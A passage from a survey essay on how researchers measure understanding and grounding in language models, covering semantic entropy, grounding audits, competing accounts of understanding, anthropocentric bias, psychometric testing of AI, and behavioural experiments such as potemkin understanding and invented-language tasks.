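2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, so is the other. A second, smaller language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability *p*ₖ of a group is its share of the answers, and the semantic entropy is

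*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times, in ten different wordings. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, whatever the answers mean. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so it is 0 if all ten mean Canberra and 0.72 bits if eight mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. If five mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and two mean Melbourne, it is 1.49 bits, and a user would be wise to check the answer.

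*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as highly competitive at detecting hallucinations but computationally demanding, because the model must answer each question many times. The paper's own statistical estimate reaches the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. Another way to reduce computation is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity.

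Later work has shown how much the measure depends on the second step. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses a different entailment model because the usual one wouldn't run on its software. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cutoff of 0.75, instead of using entailment. These versions share a name but may sort the same answers differently. Mutual entailment can also separate answers that don't conflict. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the two count as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the probabilities of a model's answers can change a lot after small changes to the model, which makes the score unreliable by itself.

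A deeper limitation is that the score depends only on the model's own probabilities, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten gets a perfect 0, as Dragonevskiy's collapsed models did on exploitability. Low semantic entropy shows only that the answers agree, although *HalluScan* takes it to suggest "factual grounding". LOOK-UP would score 0 on every entry in its table. Semantic entropy is a useful warning of uncertainty, and computing it requires a working judgement of when two sentences mean the same thing, but it doesn't measure whether they mean anything to the model that produced them.

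### Grading grounding on several criteria

Each of these measures captures something different, so one option is to report several together. *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes replacing the question of whether a system is grounded with an audit. The auditor first states the context, the type of meaning, the disturbances the system should withstand and the range of situations that count. Armstrong's set of environments covers much of this. The type of meaning matters because a word can refer to things in the world, support inferences or carry social obligations, and "marriage" does all three.

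Their example is a robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". The audit has five parts:

- **Authenticity.** The machinery that connects words to meanings must be inside the robot. In the strong form, the robot must also have acquired it by learning or evolution.
- **Preservation.** Single words such as "red" and "mug" must keep their intended meanings.
- **Faithfulness.** The robot's interpretation of the whole command must match what the speaker meant, and the machinery behind the match must have developed because it led to success.
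- **Robustness.** A typing error or a change in the lighting should shift the interpretation only slightly.
- **Compositionality.** A robot that knows "left of" and "behind" should cope with "the red mug behind the bowl" without having met that phrase.

Most of these yield a number. Preservation, for instance, is the distance between the intended meaning of a word and the meaning the system gives it. For the causal part of faithfulness, a researcher switches off some internal mechanism *M* and sees how much performance suffers:

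effect of *M* = Pr(success | *M* on) − Pr(success | *M* off)

If a robot finds the right mug 90% of the time with the mechanism and 60% without it, the effect is 0.3. Even when the effect is large, Quigley and Maynard also require evidence that training produced the mechanism because it helped with tasks of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a similar requirement.

The separate scores show how a system falls short. Quigley and Maynard use "parrot" for a system such as a lookup table, which gives accurate answers but can't combine known parts into new wholes. A program that proves theorems by fixed rules is a "brittle expert", because it reasons correctly but fails when its input contains a typing error.

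They call a text-only language model "fluent empty" when the task concerns the physical world. In their assessment, such models match human judgements of meaning fairly well, tolerate small changes of wording and combine words productively, though less systematically than programs built on explicit rules. Training has selected the models' internal machinery for success with language, so the models can meet the causal requirement for linguistic tasks. They meet it for tasks in the physical world only if their training included some interaction with that world. Models that also learn from images do somewhat better.

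This verdict rests mostly on argument and other people's findings. Quigley and Maynard mention a test of their own, of whether models can handle new combinations of words, but several models scored close to the maximum, so the test was too easy to rank them. The verdict also depends on how a model was trained. Quigley and Maynard think training on people's preferences links a model to the world only indirectly, while Coelho Mollo and Millière count such training in a model's favour. A model that learns by running its code and checking whether it works has a better claim to interacting with the world, at least where the task is about computers.

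The audit leaves many decisions to the auditor. Distance between meanings is easy to define for a robot that points at the wrong part of a picture, but there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two promises are. Quigley and Maynard also don't specify how small an error must be, since a system for medical diagnosis needs tighter limits than a casual chatbot. The causal requirement is the hardest to check, because a researcher would first have to find the relevant mechanism among billions of parameters. Quigley and Maynard expect many evaluations to show only that a system's interpretations match the intended ones, and they leave open whether a match without the right history is grounding or a reliable coincidence.

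## How are indicators of understanding chosen?

Quigley and Maynard's auditor must state in advance which kinds of evidence will count. Anyone who picks an indicator of understanding makes a similar choice, often without stating it. For example, researchers who give a model unfamiliar problems assume that understanding is related to solving them, while those who search the model's internal activity assume it is related to that activity.

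### Four scientists and anxiety

Chen and colleagues recognise two core accounts of understanding, one based on internal models and the other on abilities. The accounts can be combined, and either can include further requirements about causal history or subjective experience. To show how much the choice matters, they imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded the system's internal activity and found layers that correspond to key features of anxiety. Dr A points to its excellent benchmark scores. Dr E cites its training and its interactions with the world, and Dr P asks whether it has ever felt anxious.

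Dr M shares Dr Decode's view that understanding depends on internal structure, so two systems could give every patient the same advice even though only one understands anxiety. Where the structure came from doesn't matter. Dr M still has to say which structure is the right one. A state that becomes active whenever the word "anxiety" appears is presumably not enough, but a set of states that links worry to avoidance, and avoidance to further worry, is a better candidate. Dr M's evidence is also less direct than it looks, because decoding techniques often rely on correlations and can be unreliable.

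Dr A, like Dr Benchmark, judges understanding by performance, and considers the system's internal activity only as a clue to how it would perform on questions nobody has asked yet. This fits how most developers test their systems. But Chen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely care about the particular questions in a benchmark. They use the answers to infer a more general ability, and the answers don't show how general it is. If EQUATION accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum.

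Even a test with new cases depends on a view about which changes should matter. If an examiner changes a patient's name, the system's assessment of the patient's anxiety should stay the same. If the examiner adds that the patient drinks ten cups of coffee a day, the assessment should probably change. Whoever writes such a test relies on a simple theory of anxiety and expects the system's answers to fit it. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether the two core accounts converge in practice, even if they differ in principle.

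Dr E's requirement makes a difference when performance and internal structure are both the same. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If we want to say that the therapist understands only the Alex it has talked to, the relevant evidence is the record of its contacts, because its scores and internal activity would be the same for either Alex. History can't be enough by itself, since a tape recorder in a clinic would then understand anxiety too. Dr E and Dr A may also want different things from developers, because training on text written by other AI systems can raise a model's scores while weakening its connection to real patients.

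Dr P's view has some support in ordinary speech. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly. If understanding anxiety also requires experiencing it, neither scores nor decoded states are enough, and Dr P's requirement has no indicator, because there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which experience is the only way to acquire the right internal model of love, but understanding love just means having that model. Dr M's evidence would then be relevant again.

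Giving each scientist a separate benchmark wouldn't end the disagreement, because every benchmark measures performance, and only Dr A thinks understanding could be performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the best account may depend on what a system is for. Performance may matter most for a tool, internal structure for a system that scientists study to learn about chess or the human mind, and history and experience for a companion or therapist. The choice can matter in practice, for example when a regulator decides whether an AI psychiatrist may prescribe drugs. The regulator has good reason to listen mainly to Dr A and Dr M, because a prescriber's own experience of anxiety doesn't make the wrong drug any less harmful to a patient.

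### Starting from what the concept is for

Queloz and Beckmann take the question of purpose further and ask why people have a concept of understanding at all. People constantly rely on pilots, doctors and mechanics, so they need to know whose competence will hold up in unfamiliar conditions. A track record is a limited guide because it takes effort to compile, covers only a small part of what someone can do, and mostly comes from routine cases.

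Queloz and Beckmann propose that people use understanding as a proxy for the competence it supports, because understanding is quicker to check. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but a mechanic knows how the radiator, coolant and thermostat affect one another and can therefore deal with a fault that no rule covers. A few questions are enough to reveal this difference, and they also help people decide whom to learn from.

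Other philosophers disagree about the purpose of the concept of understanding. Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus see no need to look for anything beyond competence. Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence can have many sources, and that the word "understanding" refers to the kind that comes from grasping how something works. Kepler predicts the planets because he has grasped how they move, while Achilles wins battles largely through strength and reflexes. Michael Hannon thinks the concept serves to identify good explainers. For Queloz and Beckmann, looking for good explainers is one way of finding competent people. Their case rests on how well their hypothesis fits the way people use the word, since there is no record of how the concept arose.

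They define understanding as a mental model that makes it possible to predict and compress data about a domain, and they derive five indicators from this definition. One is a concise explanation, because someone who can state a few principles that cover many cases probably has a short model. But some people who understand a subject deeply give incomprehensible lectures, and a language model trained on thousands of textbooks can repeat their explanations without understanding them. Researchers have also found models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

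Accurate prediction of new data is the most direct evidence of a good model, but a system can also predict accurately by using a shortcut. In a study that Queloz and Beckmann cite elsewhere, researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It was reliable partly because it used actors' names that happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in the training data, and swapping the name often reversed its classification. Understanding also doesn't always allow prediction, since historians may understand why a war broke out but be unable to predict the next one.

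Success on hard, unfamiliar problems is meant to rule out memorisation. However, examiners usually judge difficulty by what people find hard, and they can seldom be sure that a problem is unfamiliar to a system trained on much of the internet. Questions about what would have happened in other circumstances test whether someone knows what depends on what. An examiner can use a spare engine to check a mechanic's answer about what would happen if the thermostat stuck shut, but can only judge the plausibility of an answer about what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated.

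The last indicator is that errors follow a pattern. EQUATION always overestimates how far objects fall, and anyone who knows why can tell when to trust it. Queloz and Beckmann expect an agent without understanding to fail erratically, but a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less" also makes regular mistakes. A pattern is evidence of understanding only if it comes from a sensible simplification, and recognising one requires knowledge of the subject.

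Queloz and Beckmann accept that the indicators are fallible. They argue that it is hard, "at least for human agents", to do well on all of them consistently without a mental model. Success on the whole set is therefore much better evidence than success on one.

Starting from a purpose still requires an account of understanding. The five indicators depend on the claims that people use the concept of understanding to find robust competence and that a mental model supports this competence. Hannon would presumably give explanations more weight, while Koralus would care about them only as far as they help predict performance. Dr P could add that an anxious person who wants to be understood may not be looking for a competent adviser. The approach does give people a way to argue about indicators, because one that doesn't help identify who will succeed in new cases doesn't belong on the list.

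### Anthropocentric bias

Some of these indicators may work only for people. Queloz and Beckmann think that human understanding takes the form of a few clear principles partly because people need to display it to win trust and pass it on to students. A system trained only to predict accurately has neither need, and may end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. If so, a poor explanation is weaker evidence against understanding in a machine than in a person.

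A machine may also have some of the abilities that people associate with understanding but lack others. A person who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out and spot mistakes in it, so an examiner who has seen one of these abilities can reasonably expect the others. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference is risky for language models, because many mechanisms work in parallel inside them and each ability may depend on different ones.

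Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss errors that come from judging machines by human standards without good reason. They distinguish competence, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, from performance, how well a system does in practice. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and nerves can make a competent student perform badly. Researchers often warn that a model's success may not reflect competence. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are less careful about failure, and tend to overlook causes other than a lack of competence.

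The way a task is posed can affect how well a model does on it. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which sentence it gives a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better on the second test. Answering the question also requires the ability to make explicit judgements about grammar, which isn't part of being sensitive to it.

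Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. In one experiment, people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences nested inside other sentences. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Sometimes a model only needs more computation. One experimental model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the ___ "were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more steps.

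It is hard to tell when such an explanation is just an excuse. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which the models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

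Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure doesn't count against a competence if its cause lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to normal success. Claims about the cause need to be checked, because otherwise someone defending a model could explain away every failure. This may require looking inside the model, but there are also simpler checks. For example, if a model fails a task because it counts badly, it should succeed when it can run code to count.

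Millière and Rathkopf call the tendency to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that has only memorised a table of sums, as LOOK-UP might, isn't competent at addition, but they think a model that has learned a general method is, even if no person adds that way. This view is reasonable, but it assumes that competence depends on how general a method is rather than how closely it resembles what the brain does. Searle would reject that assumption because he tied understanding to the causal powers of brains.

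One argument for using human thinking as the standard is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they would use those abilities to guide the search and revise the categories as researchers learn more about machines, much as Chang describes scientists revising their standards of temperature. If a definition of understanding requires brain tissue, no experiment on a computer could count in favour of understanding.

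Critics can also set the human standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a neural network while ignoring the mistakes people make.

### Should AI systems take human tests?

Many developers report how their models do on exams and psychological tests written for people. *A Definition of AGI* adapts a range of these tests into a measure of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of testing to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where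 a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

Psychologists design a questionnaire by studying how people's answers vary together. In a simple model, a person's answer to a question is

answer = constant + loading × trait + noise

A loading is how strongly a trait, such as open-mindedness, influences an answer. To compare two groups fairly, psychologists look for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, equal scores may not mean equal levels of the trait.

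Sühr and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and a standard personality questionnaire. One question asks respondents how much they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

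They also warn against reading much into similar average scores. Human averages on a five-point scale are often close to the middle, and personality questionnaires reverse the scoring of some questions to balance the others. A model that always answers "agree a little" gets 4 on an ordinary question and 2 on a reversed one. With equal numbers of each, it averages 3, which looks like a normal personality.

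The comparison of loadings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human answers came from 470 different people, while the GPT-4 answers came from one model with some randomness in its replies. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, we would also learn little about open-mindedness from the variation in their answers. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. But they report that other setups, such as instructing a model to play different characters, did not produce measurement invariance either. They also cite *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which compared models' results on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks. The rankings did not support using the questionnaires to predict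 that behaviour.

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) seems from its title to take the opposite side. It recommends adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the test-taker's answers so far. The method builds on statistical models like Rasch's, adding terms for how well a question separates strong from weak candidates and how easy its answer is to guess. Researchers have used such models to estimate scores on MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions, from only 100 questions. They have also found faulty questions by looking for ones that weaker AI models were more likely than stronger ones to get right.

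The two proposals are compatible, because Zhuang and colleagues want to borrow the methods of human testing but estimate each question's properties from AI systems' answers. A score of 1.6 would then mean 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the systems tested, and would not show how a system compares with people. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) takes a similar middle position, recommending that researchers check the assumptions behind each human test and develop new tests for traits that AI systems have.

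The case against using human tests is strongest for personality questionnaires, which have no right answers, so a score gets its meaning only from calibration on people. A correct proof or a working program is an achievement whether a person or an AI system produces it. Calibration still matters when people infer other abilities from the result, for example when they trust a model's legal research because it passed the bar exam. Sühr and colleagues mention a judge in Wyoming who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

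### Could we do without the word?

Perhaps researchers should stop applying the word "understanding" to machines if it brings many human assumptions with it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common, and becoming more common, in work on language models. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argue that they may hold back research. Examples include the assumptions that a model has to reason in natural language and that it should take tests written for people.

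Some critics would describe language models only in mathematical or statistical terms, such as matrix multiplication and pattern matching. Others think it doesn't matter how a model works as long as its output is good. Queloz and Beckmann answer both with the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis.

A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis needs to know whether the patterns the model uses reflect the causes of the disease or only the way people write about it. Calling the process pattern matching doesn't settle this, and neither does a mathematical description of the model, which would be just as true if the diagnosis were absurd. A model can score 95% on a medical benchmark by using shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. The doctor could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar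 depends on what disease the patient has, which she is still trying to find out.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis has to ask about the process that produced it. Would the diagnosis change if the causes of the illness were different? Does it fit with the model's answers about treatment? Has the model learned a general rule or only stored examples? Each question tests for something philosophers have proposed as the mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that any vocabulary that can separate trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones reintroduces the concept of understanding, whether or not anyone uses the word.

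This argument works best for unusual cases. Doctors rely on blood tests every day without asking whether the machine understands blood, because someone has checked its accuracy on similar samples. A track record may also be enough when an AI system does routine work under conditions that others have tested thoroughly. When the case is new, the doctor has to ask how the model reached its answer.

The doctor may not need the concept of understanding to ask this. She could say that the model "tracks the structure of the disease" and infer that its answer is more reliable, without implying that it feels anything or could teach a class. Queloz and Beckmann would say that this is understanding under another name. But they also want to remove the inferences that fail for language models, such as the inference that a model that explains something well will also perform well, and Strawson might have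 asked whether the concept that remains is still the original one. The doctor doesn't have to settle that question, but she still needs evidence of how the model reached its diagnosis. If she can't look inside the model, she has to get that evidence by asking it more questions.

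## What do tests of behaviour show?

A doctor who can't look inside a model needs questions that it would answer differently if it understood the disease than if it only imitated medical writing. Several researchers built experiments on this idea in 2025 and 2026. Most tested whether two abilities that usually go together in people, such as defining a word and using it, also go together in language models.

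### Keystone sets and potemkins

When a student can say what a haiku is, teachers assume that the student could also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, worked out what this assumption depends on. They start from the set *X* of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haikus and sentences that might define the word. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Only one interpretation, *f*∗, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of texts for which the following holds:

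if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*∗(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*∗

Any person who misunderstands the concept will misjudge at least one text in *S*, so a person who judges them all correctly must interpret it correctly. This is why an exam can test a concept with a few questions.

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways: some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner can catch both mistakes with one poem whose lines have five, eight and five syllables. People with either misunderstanding will accept it as a haiku, so anyone who rejects it has the right interpretation, which makes that poem alone a keystone set.

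A model might apply the syllable rule correctly except to poems about winter, all of which it accepts. It rejects the frog poem and so passes the exam with a wrong interpretation. The examiner had no reason to include a winter poem, because no person makes that mistake. The proof that passing implies understanding relied on *f* being in *F*ₕ, which is not true of this model. A human exam is therefore valid for language models only if their possible misunderstandings resemble human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues write this condition as *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, where *F*ₗ is the set of interpretations a model might have, although it would be enough for *F*ₗ to contain nothing outside *F*ₕ. They say a model has potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation.

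To look for such cases, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

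GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered correctly that they don't.

The potemkin rate is meant to show how often a model fails to use a concept it has defined correctly. The average was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The first of these numbers is easy to misread. A model that guesses whether an example fits will be wrong half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misjudged about 28% of the examples. Correcting for guessing is reasonable, but it makes the result look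 worse at first sight, and it means that the 0.55 can't be compared directly with the other two rates, which are ordinary error rates. (The conference version prints 0.44 in place of 0.55, but the seven models' rates are the same in both versions and average 0.55.)

Some of the failures may have little to do with understanding the concept. One game-theory task required a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes with no number repeated. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A person who understands this could easily get the table wrong without pen and paper. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to produce an example in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to produce an example of a psychological bias. Each result is based on about ten answers.

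The study also lacks a human error rate for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but students do memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding even in people.

The researchers anticipated this objection and tried larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct judgements of examples. They counted a concept as understood if the model went on to judge ten more examples correctly. Models passed this test 19% of the time with the definition alone, and 40% with four extra judgements. The researchers call the gain modest, though the rate doubled. If a model had an independent 28% chance of misjudging each example, it would get ten in a row right only about 4% of the time, not 19%, so the models probably knew some concepts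 well and others poorly.

### Models that mark their own work

A second procedure by Mancoridis and colleagues uses no human graders. It starts with questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. When a model answers one correctly, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and later grades its own answers. It also writes and grades a slightly wrong version of each answer, which shows whether it simply approves everything. In one example, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

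An unexpected grade means the model made a mistake, either in the answer or in the grading. The researchers treat the rate of unexpected grades as a lower bound, because a model can also approve its own wrong answer. The reported average is 0.62, but this figure is also doubled, and the models gave an unexpected grade about 31% of the time. Not every mistake is a misunderstanding, since a model that understands a concept can still make a calculation error, and when grading it was instructed to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct.

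In a simpler check, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. On average, models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. The MMLU procedure ranked these two models in the opposite order, with unexpected grades 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o.

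Developers have since replaced all nine models tested in these experiments, and we can't infer from the rates how their successors would do. The argument about keystone sets doesn't depend on the rates. Anyone who uses a human exam to show that a new model understands something still has to give a reason to think the exam can detect the kinds of misunderstanding the model would have.

### Instructions to write unlikely text

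The potemkin experiments looked for models that seem to understand more than they do. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont instead tested the claim that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a model writes. This is a strong version of the idea behind "stochastic parrot", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for a system that produces plausible text without understanding it.

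Ordinary questions are a poor test of this, because the correct answer is usually also a likely piece of text. The Vermont researchers therefore described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in them, without giving any examples. To follow the instructions, a model would have to write text that is very unlikely given its training data. The researchers searched eight collections of training text for 19 typical strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

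They tested five models, counting Alibaba's Qwen3 as two because they ran it both with and without a stage of reasoning before the answer. The other three were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, and a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained only to predict text. Each model ran 50 times on each of seven rules.

Three of the rules involved stories and pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". In the baseline condition, the model wrote an ordinary English story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that only echoes its prompt should use the rare pairs about equally often in the second and third conditions.

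The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in a story. For the first three models, it leaves out any extra text around the story.

| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Seeing the pairs in the prompt had a small effect. The instruction to use them had a very large effect, except in Llama 3, where the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance. This rules out simple echoing in the other models. But it is weak evidence that they understood anything complicated, because a story in a language without a dictionary has no correct content, and a model could do well by stringing rare pairs together.

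Under two further rules, the models had to add a second, irrelevant verb next to every main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". One of the rules also said that the extra verb should be unrelated to the first and feel random. English verbs that appear close together usually have related meanings, so this goes against a strong habit. With this added instruction, the two verbs' vectors were less similar for every model, and the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

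The translation rules are the most convincing, because they have answer keys. In one, the model translates between two invented systems that share the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz". These mark the past, present and future in the first system, but the future, past and present in the second. Copying "-qw" from a past-tense verb would put the verb in the future tense, so the model has to work out that the past now takes "-jx". This rule has about 15 such constraints, and all five models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did.

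A harder version, with about 17 constraints, uses mostly digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, where 1 means that the output contains the same short character sequences as the answer key in the same proportions. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had medians of 0. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes gave exactly the right translation, which is much better evidence than scoring higher than random strings.

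Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions that depend on what the instructions mean. They call their result an existence proof, not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. They examined only output, so they can't tell how a model represents a rule, or whether a model that failed had missed the rule or had been unable to write the answer. They also distinguish having a meaning from being able to reason with it, and note that some human knowledge depends on perception and experience. Performance fell sharply without familiar letters, which suggests that the models still rely heavily on surface patterns.

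All these models date from 2024 and 2025, but their age matters less here than for the potemkin rates, which measure failures that newer models may not share. Qwen3's success shows that training a network mainly on text can produce the ability tested, so it will still count against the strong parrot hypothesis however later models perform.

This evidence is weaker against Bender and Koller's octopus argument. The invented languages relate symbols to other symbols and to English words, so an octopus that had learned to follow English instructions could in principle translate them without knowing what a cat is. Bender and Koller would have to explain how it learned to follow instructions, but they could still deny that it understands what the sentences are about.

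### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also go beyond surface patterns and still infer the wrong rule. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the solver sees a few demonstrations of one grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. A rule might involve counting, or recognising a shape that has turned on its side. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles of this type, and researchers usually score only the final grid.

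Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest object and delete the rest". People see the colours, but a model may receive the grid as text, with a number for each colour. If the largest object in every demonstration also happens to have the highest colour number, "keep the object with the highest number" fits the demonstrations equally well. When the same coincidence holds in the test grid, a model that uses this rule gives the correct answer.

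*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that can expose such cases. The researchers asked each model for both the finished grid and the rule in words, and human judges assessed whether the rule captured the intended abstraction. The usual score overestimates a model's grasp of the concept when the grid is correct but the rule is not the intended one. A wrong grid with the intended rule suggests that the score underestimates it, because the model identified the pattern but applied it incorrectly. Millière and Rathkopf would call this a failure of performance rather than competence.

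The method assumes that the stated rule is related to how the model solved the puzzle. In support of this, the researchers found that the rules almost always fitted the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. A wrong grid that follows from a wrong rule is good evidence, since the two are unlikely to match by accident. The evidence is weaker when a correct grid comes with an unintended rule, because the intended rule produces the same grid and the fit can't show which rule the model used. A further puzzle could show this if its largest object did not have the highest number.

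A few demonstrations are always compatible with many rules, and the intended rule is the one people find natural. A model that uses another compatible rule has found a real regularity and made no logical error. But it has not understood the concept the puzzle's author had in mind, so people cannot rely on it to apply that concept elsewhere.

The results depend on the kind of model as well as the date. The 2025 study found that models trained to reason before answering produced far more correct grids than GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5 VL, which did not have that training. A finding about one group's stated rules may not hold for the other.

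### Explanations that match the measurements

Judges can compare a rule for a puzzle with what the puzzle's author intended, and an explanation of how a machine works with the machine itself. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) made this second comparison in two engineering tasks between late December 2025 and late January 2026. It mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check.

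In the first task, the model tried to speed up small programs by changing how a compiler translated them into instructions for the processor. It could choose from 12 changes and saw only indirect measurements of what the processor was doing. In the second, it could choose from 24 changes to the training of a small image-recognition network and saw direct measurements, such as the network's error. Each run had ten rounds. In each round, the model read the measurements, gave a hypothesis about the cause of the problem, made a change and learned the result.

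Chacón Sartori calls an explanation coherent if its steps fit together, and grounded if the measurement it refers to changes as it predicts. (This sense of "grounded" differs from the one that applies to symbols and their referents.) With the compiler, 72% of the model's changes helped, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. With the network, 60% of the changes helped and 90% of the explanations matched.

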